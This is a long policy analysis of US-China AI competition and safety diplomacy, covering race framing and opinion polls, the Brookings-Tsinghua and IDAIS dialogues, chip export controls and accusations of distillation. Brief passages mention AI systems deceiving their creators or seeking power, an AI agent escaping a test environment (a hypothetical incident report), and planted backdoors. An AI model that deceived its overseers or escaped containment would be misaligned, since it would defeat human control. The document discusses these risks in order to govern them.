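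Katzke and Futerman think verification could work because a superintelligence project would look quite different from civilian AI. That seems optimistic, given Sullivan's point that one model can serve both medicine and war. The data centres that train it can also serve both. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of expert papers, also judges traditional arms control a poor fit for AGI and suggests new arrangements, such as an "AI cartel" to separate military from civilian uses.

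Some strategists accept the rivalry but reject an unlimited race. They doubt that voluntary pauses by companies can stop governments from competing. They want to deter rivals from seeking dominance, keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and stay economically competitive. Deterrence requires some contact between rivals, because a threat works only if the other side understands it.

Experts also disagree about the military assumption. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. If he is right, winning the race would bring a smaller military advantage than either Aschenbrenner or Katzke and Futerman assume. Rendall and colleagues add that an unfounded fear of a first strike could still make governments quick to attack in a crisis.

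### Do race messages change people's minds?

In the closest experiment on this question, Zhang and Dafoe (2019, *Artificial Intelligence*) surveyed 2,000 Americans, who all read that analysts believed an "AI arms race" between the United States and China was beginning. One group read nothing more. A second group also read a nationalist message about staying ahead of China, a third read a warning from Elon Musk that the race could cause a third world war, and a fourth read a similar warning with a quotation from Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of the world.

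Respondents then judged two statements. The first was that America should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind, even if this worsened the race. The second was that America should work hard to cooperate with China, even if it had to give up some advantages. The shares that agreed are rounded from the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix B*.

| Message | People | Invest more in military AI | Cooperate with China |
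|---|---|---|---|
| Arms-race prompt only | 510 | 49% | 49% |
| Stay ahead of China | 505 | 48% | 46% |
| Risk of war | 493 | 46% | 50% |
| Common humanity | 492 | 50% | 51% |

The nationalist message barely changed either answer. Only the war warning had a statistically detectable effect, and it reduced support for military investment. The results chapter, *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, reports a 27% reduction, but the change was smaller than that figure suggests. The share that agreed fell by about three percentage points, while the share that disagreed rose from 14% to 20%.

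Many people also saw no conflict between competing and cooperating. Answers to the two statements were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.05. Of those who wanted cooperation, 29% also wanted more military investment.

The experiment can't show what the word "race" does, because everyone read it, including the comparison group. The prompt may already have affected respondents before they read the messages. They had probably also heard similar claims about China in the news, so one more paragraph was unlikely to change their views much.

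Messages that present China as a security threat, without focusing on AI, seem to have more effect. *Do external threats increase bipartisanship in the United States* describes an experiment in which Americans read real warnings about China, attributed to either Biden or Trump. The warnings made Democrats and Republicans more assertive on foreign policy to a similar degree. This supports the first step of the causal claim, but people who want a firmer policy towards China can also want talks.

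A frightening scenario might even make cooperation seem more likely. *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* reports a pilot with 42 people from an online forum's chat channel, about half of whom imagined an AI crisis between the US and China before estimating the chances of cooperation. The sample is far too small and unusual to settle the question.

In another experiment, reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied how people behave during a race by pairing them for at least five rounds. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half. Unsafe choices also paid more immediately, but they raised the player's own risk of a setback, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

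The researchers had expected people to be more careful when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no difference. Attitudes to risk did not predict behaviour either. The researchers then looked for other patterns among 338 players. The odds of an unsafe choice were roughly 1.8 times as high after the opponent had made one, and players who fell behind took more risks than those who were ahead.

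These patterns fit Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which a close rival makes a team careless. They are weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been, because the researchers found them after their original hypotheses had failed. The players also risked only their own payoffs, not a disaster for everyone. If the patterns hold for governments, beliefs about who is ahead could matter as much as the word "race".

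### What voters would accept

More Americans think China is ahead in AI than think the United States is. In June 2026, Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that 36% of 3,488 adults thought China was more advanced in developing AI, while 12% named the United States and a third were not sure. American companies lead on most tests of frontier models, but politicians who warn about losing the race are speaking to many people who already think the country is behind.

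Pew also found that 43% of respondents thought it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, 34% thought it somewhat important, and 22% thought it not too important or not at all important. Among Republicans, 54% called it extremely or very important, compared with 34% of Democrats. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports that support for American leadership grows with familiarity with AI.

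But when pollsters ask voters to choose between AI safety and AI leadership, most pick safety. In April 2026, Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters about this trade-off, and a majority preferred stricter rules even if America might lose its lead to China (Swartz, 2026, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*). More Republicans supported regulation than opposed it, though the published summary gives no exact shares. In the firm's March 2025 survey, a majority also wanted to slow China's AI development, so voters do care about the rivalry.

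Jones (2026) reported a similar result in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, based on a poll commissioned by a coalition of artists' organisations. The coalition wants stricter rules on AI, which is a reason for some caution about the poll's questions.

The best comparison with Chinese opinion is a December 2025 survey of 14,239 people in seven countries, reported by Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. Respondents chose between two imaginary AI policies at a time, which differed at random in whether they favoured safety or innovation, public or private control, and national or international rules. Across all seven countries, people were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a policy if it favoured safety.

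Americans showed one of the strongest preferences for safety. The 2,036 Chinese respondents also leaned toward safety, but too weakly for the result to be statistically reliable. People in the other five countries preferred international rules to national ones, while Chinese respondents preferred national rules and Americans had no clear preference.

Chinese students at elite universities are optimistic about AI and support regulating it. The Jamestown Foundation's *How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI* found that they ranked misaligned AI last among possible causes of human extinction, below nuclear war and climate change. If future officials share that view, Beijing may remain less interested in loss of control than in other risks, whether or not Washington talks of a race.

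American voters would therefore probably accept a safety dialogue. However, none of these polls included a question about talks with Beijing, and people who want strict rules at home may still oppose concessions to China. The Irish Times' *Why the world must agree to regulate AI* (2026) sets out the argument that rivalry with China largely explains why Washington has not regulated its own AI companies, and that the two countries must reach a deal before it can. The Change Research results suggest that most voters would not insist on a deal first.

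The political penalty may instead come from donors and party colleagues. Transformer reports that Leading the Future, a campaign fund launched by OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz, raised more than $100 million. It opposes policies that it thinks would help China gain AI superiority. A member of Congress might reasonably fear that money more than an opinion poll. Lundgren and Tallberg also found that people with high incomes, degrees and professional jobs cared less about safety relative to innovation than others did, and such people have more contact with politicians.

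### Evidence from diplomacy

There appears to be no direct test of whether race framing makes governments less willing to talk, so the available evidence is testimony. Mehta said that policymakers opposed formal talks because they believed in a winner-takes-all race. At a meeting Samm Sacks attended in Shanghai in July 2025, just after the White House published its AI plan, a Chinese participant said that the plan's opening line about global dominance made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. If that experience was common, American race language weakened the officials and scholars in Beijing most likely to want a safety dialogue.

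Chinese institutions have an interest in blaming American talk of a race for making cooperation harder, but some apply the criticism to both countries. A paper published by Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, warns that defining the relationship mainly as a race will reinforce mistrust. It proposes managing risks separately from the competition over capabilities.

However, the race framing can't have been enough on its own to prevent talks, because it had not softened by the time Trump and Xi established the dialogue in September 2026. Shortly before the May 2026 summit, Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country but the United States set the global standard, yet he went on to lead the new talks. In September, the American press was quoting Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

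Calling it a race may still have delayed the talks or limited what the delegates could offer. To find out, researchers could show congressional staff or former negotiators the same proposal for talks, describing it to half of them as a move in a race and to the other half as a way to prevent accidents. They could then ask each person whether they would support a meeting, an exchange of test results or a binding limit. If the race version reduced support for limits but not for meetings, that would help explain how Trump could accept an alert system and still resist guardrails.

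## Unofficial talks while the governments were silent

American and Chinese experts kept discussing the dangers of AI after their governments stopped. Concordia AI, which studies AI safety in China, counts 12 unofficial dialogues between China and the West, according to Kimmel. The Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) have run one of them, on AI and national security, since October 2019.

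The idea came out of a Tsinghua conference that July. Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025) is the transcript of a public discussion among participants. In it, Xiao Qian, CISS's deputy director, recalls that Brookings approached a former Chinese vice foreign minister after a session on AI. Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue at Brookings, says people in both capitals were already talking about an AI arms race while the two sides barely communicated about the technology. He hoped that any norms the two countries worked out would spread to others, as had happened with nuclear non-proliferation.

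### How the meetings work

Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official under Biden, has led the American team in recent years. CISS draws on more than 20 Chinese experts, not all of whom attend every round. The Berggruen and Minderoo foundations have paid for the meetings. They take place in neutral countries, but moved online during the pandemic.

The teams published nothing for the first few years. Before the early rounds, each side wrote memos for the other, and Meserole thinks the most useful ones described how AI systems fail. If American officers believe that Chinese engineers don't know how unreliable military AI is, they may expect China to field it without safeguards and feel pressed to do the same. A Chinese memo that lists the failures accurately gives them less reason to expect this. In Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma, it raises the Americans' estimate of the chance that China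 will hold back, but only slightly, because the memos show what Chinese scholars understood and not what the armed forces were building.

Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs wargaming at Stanford's Hoover Institution, introduced scenarios to get participants away from their prepared positions. The first were short hypotheticals about subjects such as the accidental use of an AI-enabled weapon, AI-generated disinformation and the use of nuclear weapons. Schneider made sure nobody could tell which country had caused the accident. In later games, Americans and Chinese played on the same team. A team might have to decide what a government should tell its rival after an AI-guided missile has hit the wrong ship, and neither the Americans nor the Chinese would have their own country's record to defend. The two sides have taken turns writing scenarios, and Schneider says the differences between their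 choices showed what each feared most.

The teams also found that they were using the same words for different things, so they built parallel glossaries, one by each team, rather than trying to agree on one definition for each term, as Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* explains. They discussed the first six terms, including "autonomous weapons systems" and "human-machine interaction", in Munich in February 2024 and published a glossary that August. A year after the first Munich session, they proposed 20 more terms on AI risks, and each side defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025).

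Dong Ting, a CISS fellow who worked on the glossary, said during the Brookings discussion that the exercise was "about understanding why we define things differently", China Daily reported. That understanding could help negotiators who wanted to extend the Lima statement's commitment to early-warning systems. The statement leaves "human control" undefined, so they would first have to find out whether the two governments meant the same thing by it.

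### What reached the governments

Participants claim influence mainly over Geneva and Lima. Shortly before the Geneva talks, Kahl and Ryan Hass, who directs Brookings' China centre, wrote in Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* that the teams had worked quietly partly to help the two governments gain the confidence to deal with each other directly. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, also credit the dialogue with helping to prepare for the Geneva talks.

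If the unofficial dialogue helped prepare for the official meeting, the preparation was poor. In the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026), Hass called the meeting "shambolic" and "diplomatically unprepared" because the delegations arrived with different expectations about the agenda. The unofficial teams had spent nearly five years on AI in weapons, but neither government listed its defence ministry in Geneva. So the dialogue may have made it easier for the governments to agree to meet, but there is little sign that it shaped what the delegates said.

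The case that unofficial talks influenced the Lima agreement is somewhat stronger. Kahl and Hass reported in the spring of 2024 that both teams accepted human control over the final decision to use nuclear weapons, and Biden and Xi endorsed the principle in Lima that November. But Washington already held that view, and by Sullivan's timeline the official negotiation had begun months before. If the experts made a difference, it was probably in Beijing, though nobody has published evidence of how their view reached Xi.

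The dialogue continued while the governments were silent. In January 2026, members of both delegations published essays on the risks of AI use by terrorists, criminals and other non-state actors. In *AI risks from non-state actors*, Chan proposed that the two countries agree on common safety guidelines for releasing models, share information about people who try to misuse them, and set up emergency lines. Without common guidelines, if an American model refuses to help someone with a pathogen, that person can try a Chinese one, which Chan calls "safety arbitrage". The emergency lines would help if a third party attacked one country and made the attack appear to come from the other.

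In the replies to Chan, Qi Haotian, on the Chinese side, supported the proposals but wanted cooperation to proceed in small steps and not to keep AI from developing countries. Zheng Lefeng, also Chinese, doubted that two countries could contain a technology that spreads so much more easily than nuclear weapons, and wanted to take any bilateral understanding to the United Nations. Michael O'Hanlon of Brookings doubted that such measures would be enough while the major powers were using the same technologies against each other. CISS then published its own volume in Chinese that March, including an essay by Xiao on how perceptions of the risk differ.

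Eight months after Chan's essay, Trump and Xi agreed on an incident channel that resembles the proposed emergency line. The resemblance is weak evidence of influence, since hotlines are a familiar idea and many other people were recommending one.

### The scientists' dialogues

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together senior scientists from China, the West and elsewhere, including Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, to discuss extreme risks such as loss of control rather than weapons policy. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists meetings in Oxford in 2023, Beijing and Venice in 2024, and Shanghai in July 2025.

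Each of the scientists' meetings has ended with a public statement, whereas the Brookings and Tsinghua teams kept quiet for years. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) quotes the scientists' first demand, that leading developers spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. In Beijing they set red lines against systems that can copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power or deceive their creators. According to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, the Venice statement added that developers should have to show their own governments that their systems will not cross such lines.

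These proposals are much more ambitious than a glossary, though the scientists have no power to carry them out. The scientists do supply knowledge that other channels lack. China-US Focus complained that most participants in unofficial AI talks were foreign-policy and military people, with few technical experts or company staff, which was also a weakness of the official talks in Geneva.

### Which subjects rivals can share

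The more technical the talks, the greater the worry that they will help the other side. Guest and Williams, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, say participants could pass on knowledge of how to build more dangerous systems, or could reveal how advanced their own country's systems are. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams that know they are nearly level take fewer precautions, which is a reason to take the second risk seriously.

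Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, considered four areas of research. The first is verification, which means checking claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power went into training it. The others are protocols (agreed procedures and standards), infrastructure (including shared computers and software) and evaluations (tests of what a model can do). For each area, they asked whether cooperation would advance AI capabilities everywhere, help the rival in particular, expose other secrets or give someone a chance to do harm, for example by planting a backdoor.

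| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival | Exposes secrets | Opening for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

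The researchers based the ratings on their own judgement and did not weigh the benefits. They also don't say that rivals should avoid the two riskier areas altogether.

The two countries could agree on a common standard for reporting AI incidents, a type of protocol, with little risk. Both sides already have the knowledge needed to define an incident, so writing the definition would not improve anyone's models. A government could report that an AI agent had escaped from a test environment without explaining how the company trained it, and neither side would need access to the other's systems. The main remaining danger is that one country secures a definition that favors its own companies, as states have done with other standards.

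A joint test of whether models can help make a biological weapon is much riskier. Good test questions draw on specialist knowledge of pathogens, some of it secret, and someone trying to build such a model could use a reliable score to measure their progress. Sharing the techniques testers use to get a model's best performance can also help a rival improve its own models. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", a simple prompt that turned out to improve results on many tasks.

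Besides safety from leaks, talks need a topic that both sides care about. For *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) read 44 government and company documents, 30 of them Chinese, in the original languages to find shared concerns. They sorted 430 passages by the risk or policy discussed. Two researchers then rated the overlap on each topic and settled disagreements by discussion. Overlap was "strong" if most or all of the material agreed, "moderate" if there was some agreement but also important differences, and "weak" if most of the evidence pointed to different understandings or priorities.

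The American and Chinese documents overlapped strongly on reliability. The American standards agency defines it as performing "as required, without failure", and China's industry ministry uses the word in much the same way and wants standards for it. Privacy was the only risk with weak overlap. For example, the American documents put more emphasis on technology that protects personal data. The choice of documents may partly explain this result, because the study left out China's main law on personal information.

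The American half of the evidence is also outdated. It relied heavily on Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump repealed before the study appeared. The finding on reliability probably still holds, since the White House called for dependable military AI in its 2025 plan, but it needs checking against newer documents.

The two studies also seem to disagree about the most important subject, testing models for dangerous capabilities. Siddiqui and colleagues recommend that the governments themselves discuss it, while Bucknall and colleagues consider tests involving weapons especially sensitive. These positions can be partly reconciled, because officials could agree that every frontier model should be tested for its ability to help with pathogens, and what result should stop a release, without showing each other the test questions. In the early 1960s, the United States similarly gave the Soviet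 Union the basic design of locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything about the weapons.

Even in that conversation, the two sides could agree to "test for chemical risks" and then run quite different tests. A Chinese draft standard mentioned chemical and biological weapons in 2024, but a later draft dropped them. A state-linked Chinese institute did test models on hazardous chemicals, but as a type of illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. American testers ask how much a model adds to what an attacker could already find online.

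### Rivalry inside the unofficial channels

The tensions that stopped the official talks also affected the unofficial ones. Xiao told the Brookings audience that more sanctions made the dialogue harder and that geopolitical tension had limited what it achieved. Dong said that substantive discussion became increasingly difficult for a time, but that the two teams could still work together on terminology.

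Meeting in neutral countries is practical because neither team needs the other government's permission to enter. The scientists have been less cautious and have met twice in China. Participants also face suspicion. Bucknall and colleagues describe national guidelines that tell academics to check foreign partners against sanctions lists and look for military links. A Chinese expert on military AI is the kind of person these checks would flag. Still, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest source of foreign co-authors for American researchers on AI safety, and it kept that position in the later years with complete data.

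A more basic doubt, and a reasonable one for an American to have, is whether Chinese scholars can influence policy in Beijing, let alone make commitments for the government. Chan, who takes part in the dialogue, concedes much of this in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), saying that official talks matter because they provide a "green light from the top in China".

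Participants in unofficial talks may also be too hopeful. Kimmel asked seven former American officials who had negotiated with China, and six people involved in unofficial talks or AI safety, to rate twelve topics for official talks. The second group thought progress was more feasible on nearly every topic. The former officials gave only two topics better than even odds: nuclear risk and using new AI models to repair flaws in open-source software. The sample was small and drawn largely from one diplomat's contacts, but the former officials had more experience of Chinese negotiators rejecting proposals.

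R. David Edelman, an American participant who used to work in government, replies in Brookings' podcast that the critics expect the wrong thing. He says that unofficial talks explore ideas, not policies, and that governments can deny any connection with the results. Officials are too busy to spend a hundred hours discussing one problem, so they depend on outsiders who have. Xiao, from the Chinese side, similarly argues that scholars should do the research before governments are ready to talk.

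This is a fair defence of the talks as preparation, without claiming that they can bring governments to the table. That fits the record since Geneva. Totals in the Brookings transcript and in Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, suggest that the teams held three more rounds between January 2025 and June 2026, but official talks resumed only once the two presidents wanted them. It is hard to establish how much the preparation helped, partly because the deniability that Edelman values also hides anything officials took from it.

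## Chip controls and accusations of copying

Trade disputes come up in official talks, though scholars meeting unofficially can leave them aside. Chinese delegates complained about American chip controls in Geneva in 2024. Since early 2026, American officials have complained that Chinese companies build their models by copying American ones. Both are trade disputes, but they also affect who can build the most dangerous models and how soon.

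### From a ban to licensed sales

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months. Nvidia designs most of the best ones, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which sales need a licence. BIS sorts chips mainly by "total processing performance", a score that rises with the speed and precision of a chip's calculations. The controls also cover chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so Nvidia can't avoid them by shipping from Taiwan.

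The effect of a licence rule depends on how officials treat applications. They reject nearly all of them under a presumption of denial, but a seller that meets the conditions has a real chance of approval under case-by-case review.

Washington first banned sales of high-end Nvidia chips to China in October 2022, according to Asia Times. A year later BIS began to require licences for sales to Chinese-owned companies in other countries too, according to *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips and some model weights (the numbers a model learns in training). The Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule.

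Washington has also relaxed controls in return for Chinese concessions. In September 2025 BIS extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to firms they own. After Trump and Xi met in Busan, BIS suspended this "Affiliates Rule" for a year, while China suspended its new limits on rare-earth exports, according to Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10*.

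The largest concession came on 15 January 2026, when BIS began reviewing applications to export Nvidia's H200 to China case by case instead of presuming denial. The H200 is powerful, though weaker than the Blackwell chips that Trump had kept out of the Busan discussions. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* lists the conditions. For instance, a seller may not export more than half as much processing power as it ships to US customers. The buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely, and an independent laboratory must test every shipment. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* adds that the sales carry a 25% tariff.

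Fudan University scholars cited a Reuters report, published during the May 2026 summit, that the Commerce Department had approved purchases of H200s. They saw this as a move from blanket restriction to selective approval. They wrote that American companies wanted the sales, but Washington still worried that clever engineering would let Chinese firms get more out of second-tier chips than Washington intended.

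### The rule on rented computing power

Until November 2026, the controls had a large gap. A Malaysian company could buy Nvidia chips, install them in Johor and rent them to a laboratory in Beijing, because no chip went to China and no Chinese company owned one. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill to close this gap, but the Senate did not take it up immediately.

A scandal involving Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that rents computing power to Chinese firms, added pressure. American officials suspect it of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November after scrutiny of his ties to a businesswoman who used to run Megaspeed, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Bessent publicly accused the Commerce Department of acting too slowly against Megaspeed.

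The new rule took effect on 19 November. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who sells or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, or in any other country under an American arms embargo. "Significant" means a total processing performance above 12 million. An H200 scores a little under 16,000, so the threshold is roughly 760 H200s, far fewer than a company needs to train a frontier model.

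BIS tried to block the obvious ways around this. Operators must count data centres together if they link them to work as one, so they can't avoid the rule by splitting a customer's chips between two buildings. A data centre that bought its chips for a local bank also needs a licence before it reassigns them to a large Chinese customer. Data centres already serving such customers must get a licence within 90 days to continue. BIS also added licence requirements for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned buyers, and formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

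BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. The rule's authorship matters for diplomacy because Bessent, who heads the Treasury, also leads the safety talks with China. He is asking his Chinese counterparts to trust an alert system just after his department helped write a rule that cut off their companies' access to rented chips.

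Congress may go further. Senators have proposed letting Congress review licences for chip sales to China, tracking chips after sale, and compelling allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on Chinese chipmakers. In early December, The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026) reported that lawmakers were considering tougher controls in the annual defence bill.

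### Delays at Chinese laboratories

A week after the rule took effect, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported its likely effects on two Chinese companies, citing people familiar with them. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, usually puts out a major release every six months, but expects to take a year or more between releases if it loses all its overseas computing power. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, planned to release a new flagship model in November and may now have to wait until 2027.

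These are mostly forecasts. Z.ai was already late before the rule took effect, partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation. That month it released a smaller model with 750 billion parameters (a measure of size), which it says matches models three or four times as large. If Chinese engineers keep finding savings like that, the controls will hold them back less than their number of chips would lead one to expect. Ahmed (2026) estimated in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could reach nine months.

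### How distillation works

A company that wants its model to get better at fixing software can write thousands of programming problems, send them to a stronger model, and collect the answers, ideally with the reasoning behind them. It then discards the wrong answers and trains its own model to produce the correct ones. Alternatively, the stronger model can grade the weaker model's attempts, so that the weaker model learns which attempts score well.

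Distilling a model is quite different from stealing it, because the company never sees the stronger model's weights. It learns from the model's outputs, under terms that forbid using them to build a competitor. Toner (2026) told a Senate committee that Google researchers developed the original form of distillation in 2015 and that one common use today is to create training data. AI companies distil their own large models to make cheaper ones, and they largely accept academic research that uses the technique on their products, but they object when a competitor does so.

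### What the White House memo alleged

Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, sent a memo on distillation to government department heads on 23 April 2026. He wrote that foreign entities "principally based in China" were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American frontier models. He said they used tens of thousands of proxy accounts to avoid detection, and jailbreaking techniques to expose proprietary information. He promised to share information with American companies, work with them on defences and explore ways to hold the culprits accountable.

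The accusation was narrower than much of the commentary on it:

- Kratsios named no companies, as Defense One (2026) noted.
- He did not accuse the Chinese government of endorsing the campaigns, according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*.
- He wrote that models built this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original", in a passage quoted by Asia Times.
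- He called legitimate distillation a vital part of making open models.

Whether Beijing had a role in the alleged copying matters most for the talks. A government can promise to restrain its companies without admitting anything, but it can hardly do so if the other side accuses it of ordering the theft.

American officials soon became less restrained. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the day after the memo the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent Beijing a formal message. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had just unanimously approved a bill that would require a public list of offenders and allow the president to freeze their assets. On 22 July Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling its new Kimi K3 from Anthropic's Fable 5, and Bessent warned of sanctions.

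### The evidence and the Chinese replies

The most detailed published evidence is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which reports over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the laboratories went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at a time.

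| Laboratory | Exchanges | Main targets | How Anthropic says it traced them |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, censorship-safe replies | Request data led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Coding, tool use, computer use, vision | Request data matched senior staff's public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, tool use | Request data, and timing that matched its product plans |

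When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours, which is hard to explain as ordinary use. But Anthropic competes with these companies and has long supported export controls, and outsiders can't inspect its account records.

Other evidence is weaker. The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* cites researchers who got one of Alibaba's Qwen models to call itself Claude and a DeepSeek model to say OpenAI had created it. But a model could also learn to say this from the many web pages that contain chatbot answers. Bessent has said the government found watermarks from American models in many Chinese ones, which would be better evidence if he published it.

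*Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that China's foreign ministry called the April accusations groundless and urged Washington to "stop suppressing China's technological development". Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) gives a fuller reply, accusing the Americans of a double standard. It argues that researchers at Stanford and Berkeley built well-known models on data from OpenAI's systems without being accused of theft. Anthropic itself agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion in a case about pirated books. Anysphere, an American company, built a coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and admitted it only after developers noticed.

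The last example is less damaging than it sounds, because Moonshot had released K2.5 for others to build on. Elon Musk provides a better one. According to LawAI, he acknowledged in court that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent, and said that AI companies generally do this to each other. Since distillation is common, the charge against the Chinese laboratories rests on the scale of their distillation and on the fake accounts.

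In July a Moonshot employee made a different argument about Kimi K3. Fable 5 had gone public on 1 July and K3 came out on 15 July, so to copy Fable, the employee argued, Moonshot would have had to train a frontier model in 15 days (Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). The timing makes it unlikely that Moonshot built K3 from scratch on Fable's answers. But Anthropic had first released Fable on 9 June, before withdrawing it for a few weeks, and a laboratory can add data distilled from another model in the last stage of training.

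Neither side has shown how much distillation contributes. The Fudan scholars point out that it can't transfer a model's architecture, and DeepSeek has published real advances in architecture. DeepSeek also accounts for less than 1% of the exchanges Anthropic counted, though a small set of well-chosen answers can be valuable. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* explains that developers mix distilled data into long, multi-stage processes, which makes its effect hard to isolate. Just Security supports sanctions but concedes that the public record doesn't show how central distillation is to any one laboratory. Z.ai's delay may be the best clue so far. If better defences against distillation delayed its flagship model, as one anonymous person claimed, the company was relying on distillation a good deal.

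### How the disputes get into safety talks

Chinese officials already suspected in 2024 that American safety proposals were meant to hold China back, and the distillation dispute has given them another reason to think so. The Fudan scholars describe the dispute as "security concerns" turned into a tool against rivals. Before the September 2026 talks, the columnist Chen Xia predicted that they would produce a few "toothless" clauses on risk, because Washington would not compromise on access to technology or looser export controls, which he said were what China truly cared about.

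American officials fear that China will demand chips in exchange for cooperating on safety. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* describes a pattern they have in mind, in which Beijing wins concessions by saying it is behind. Washington now thinks it got a bad deal when China joined the World Trade Organization and again in the Obama administration's talks on cybersecurity. The worry is more reasonable now that the US government has suspended one export rule during a trade truce. Trump also suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed action on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China.

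The disputes could also discourage the sharing of safety information, even if nobody mentions them. If a Chinese company's agent escaped from a test and Beijing reported it through the incident channel, American officials would want to know where the agent was running. If it was on a rented cluster in Malaysia, the report would also be evidence of a possible breach of export controls. A Chinese laboratory that traced a dangerous flaw in its model to training on Claude's answers would have a similar reason to keep quiet. The two governments could promise not to use incident reports to enforce trade rules. Some industries offer similar protection to encourage people to report accidents.

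### Can the talks leave chips out?

MacCarthy and Schonander, who want only a modest technical exchange, would keep it separate from chip controls. They would rule out any deal in which Washington sold better chips in return for Chinese limits on open-source models. They also say Americans should not use the talks to hold back Chinese models, which is the purpose of export controls. Their framework borrows from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who recommends "parallel" work, in which each country improves its own safety practices and tells the other about them without making its efforts depend on the other's. Neither country would make concessions, so there would be no need to offer chips as compensation.

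People who want much tougher controls can accept this arrangement. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants the largest possible American lead and thinks that even escalating controls would not "preclude co-operation with China on AI safety". He too would keep chips off the agenda, but he also hopes for safety agreements that would place "some constraints" on Chinese AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. A Chinese negotiator who read both proposals would probably conclude that the chip controls and the safety agreements had the same purpose.

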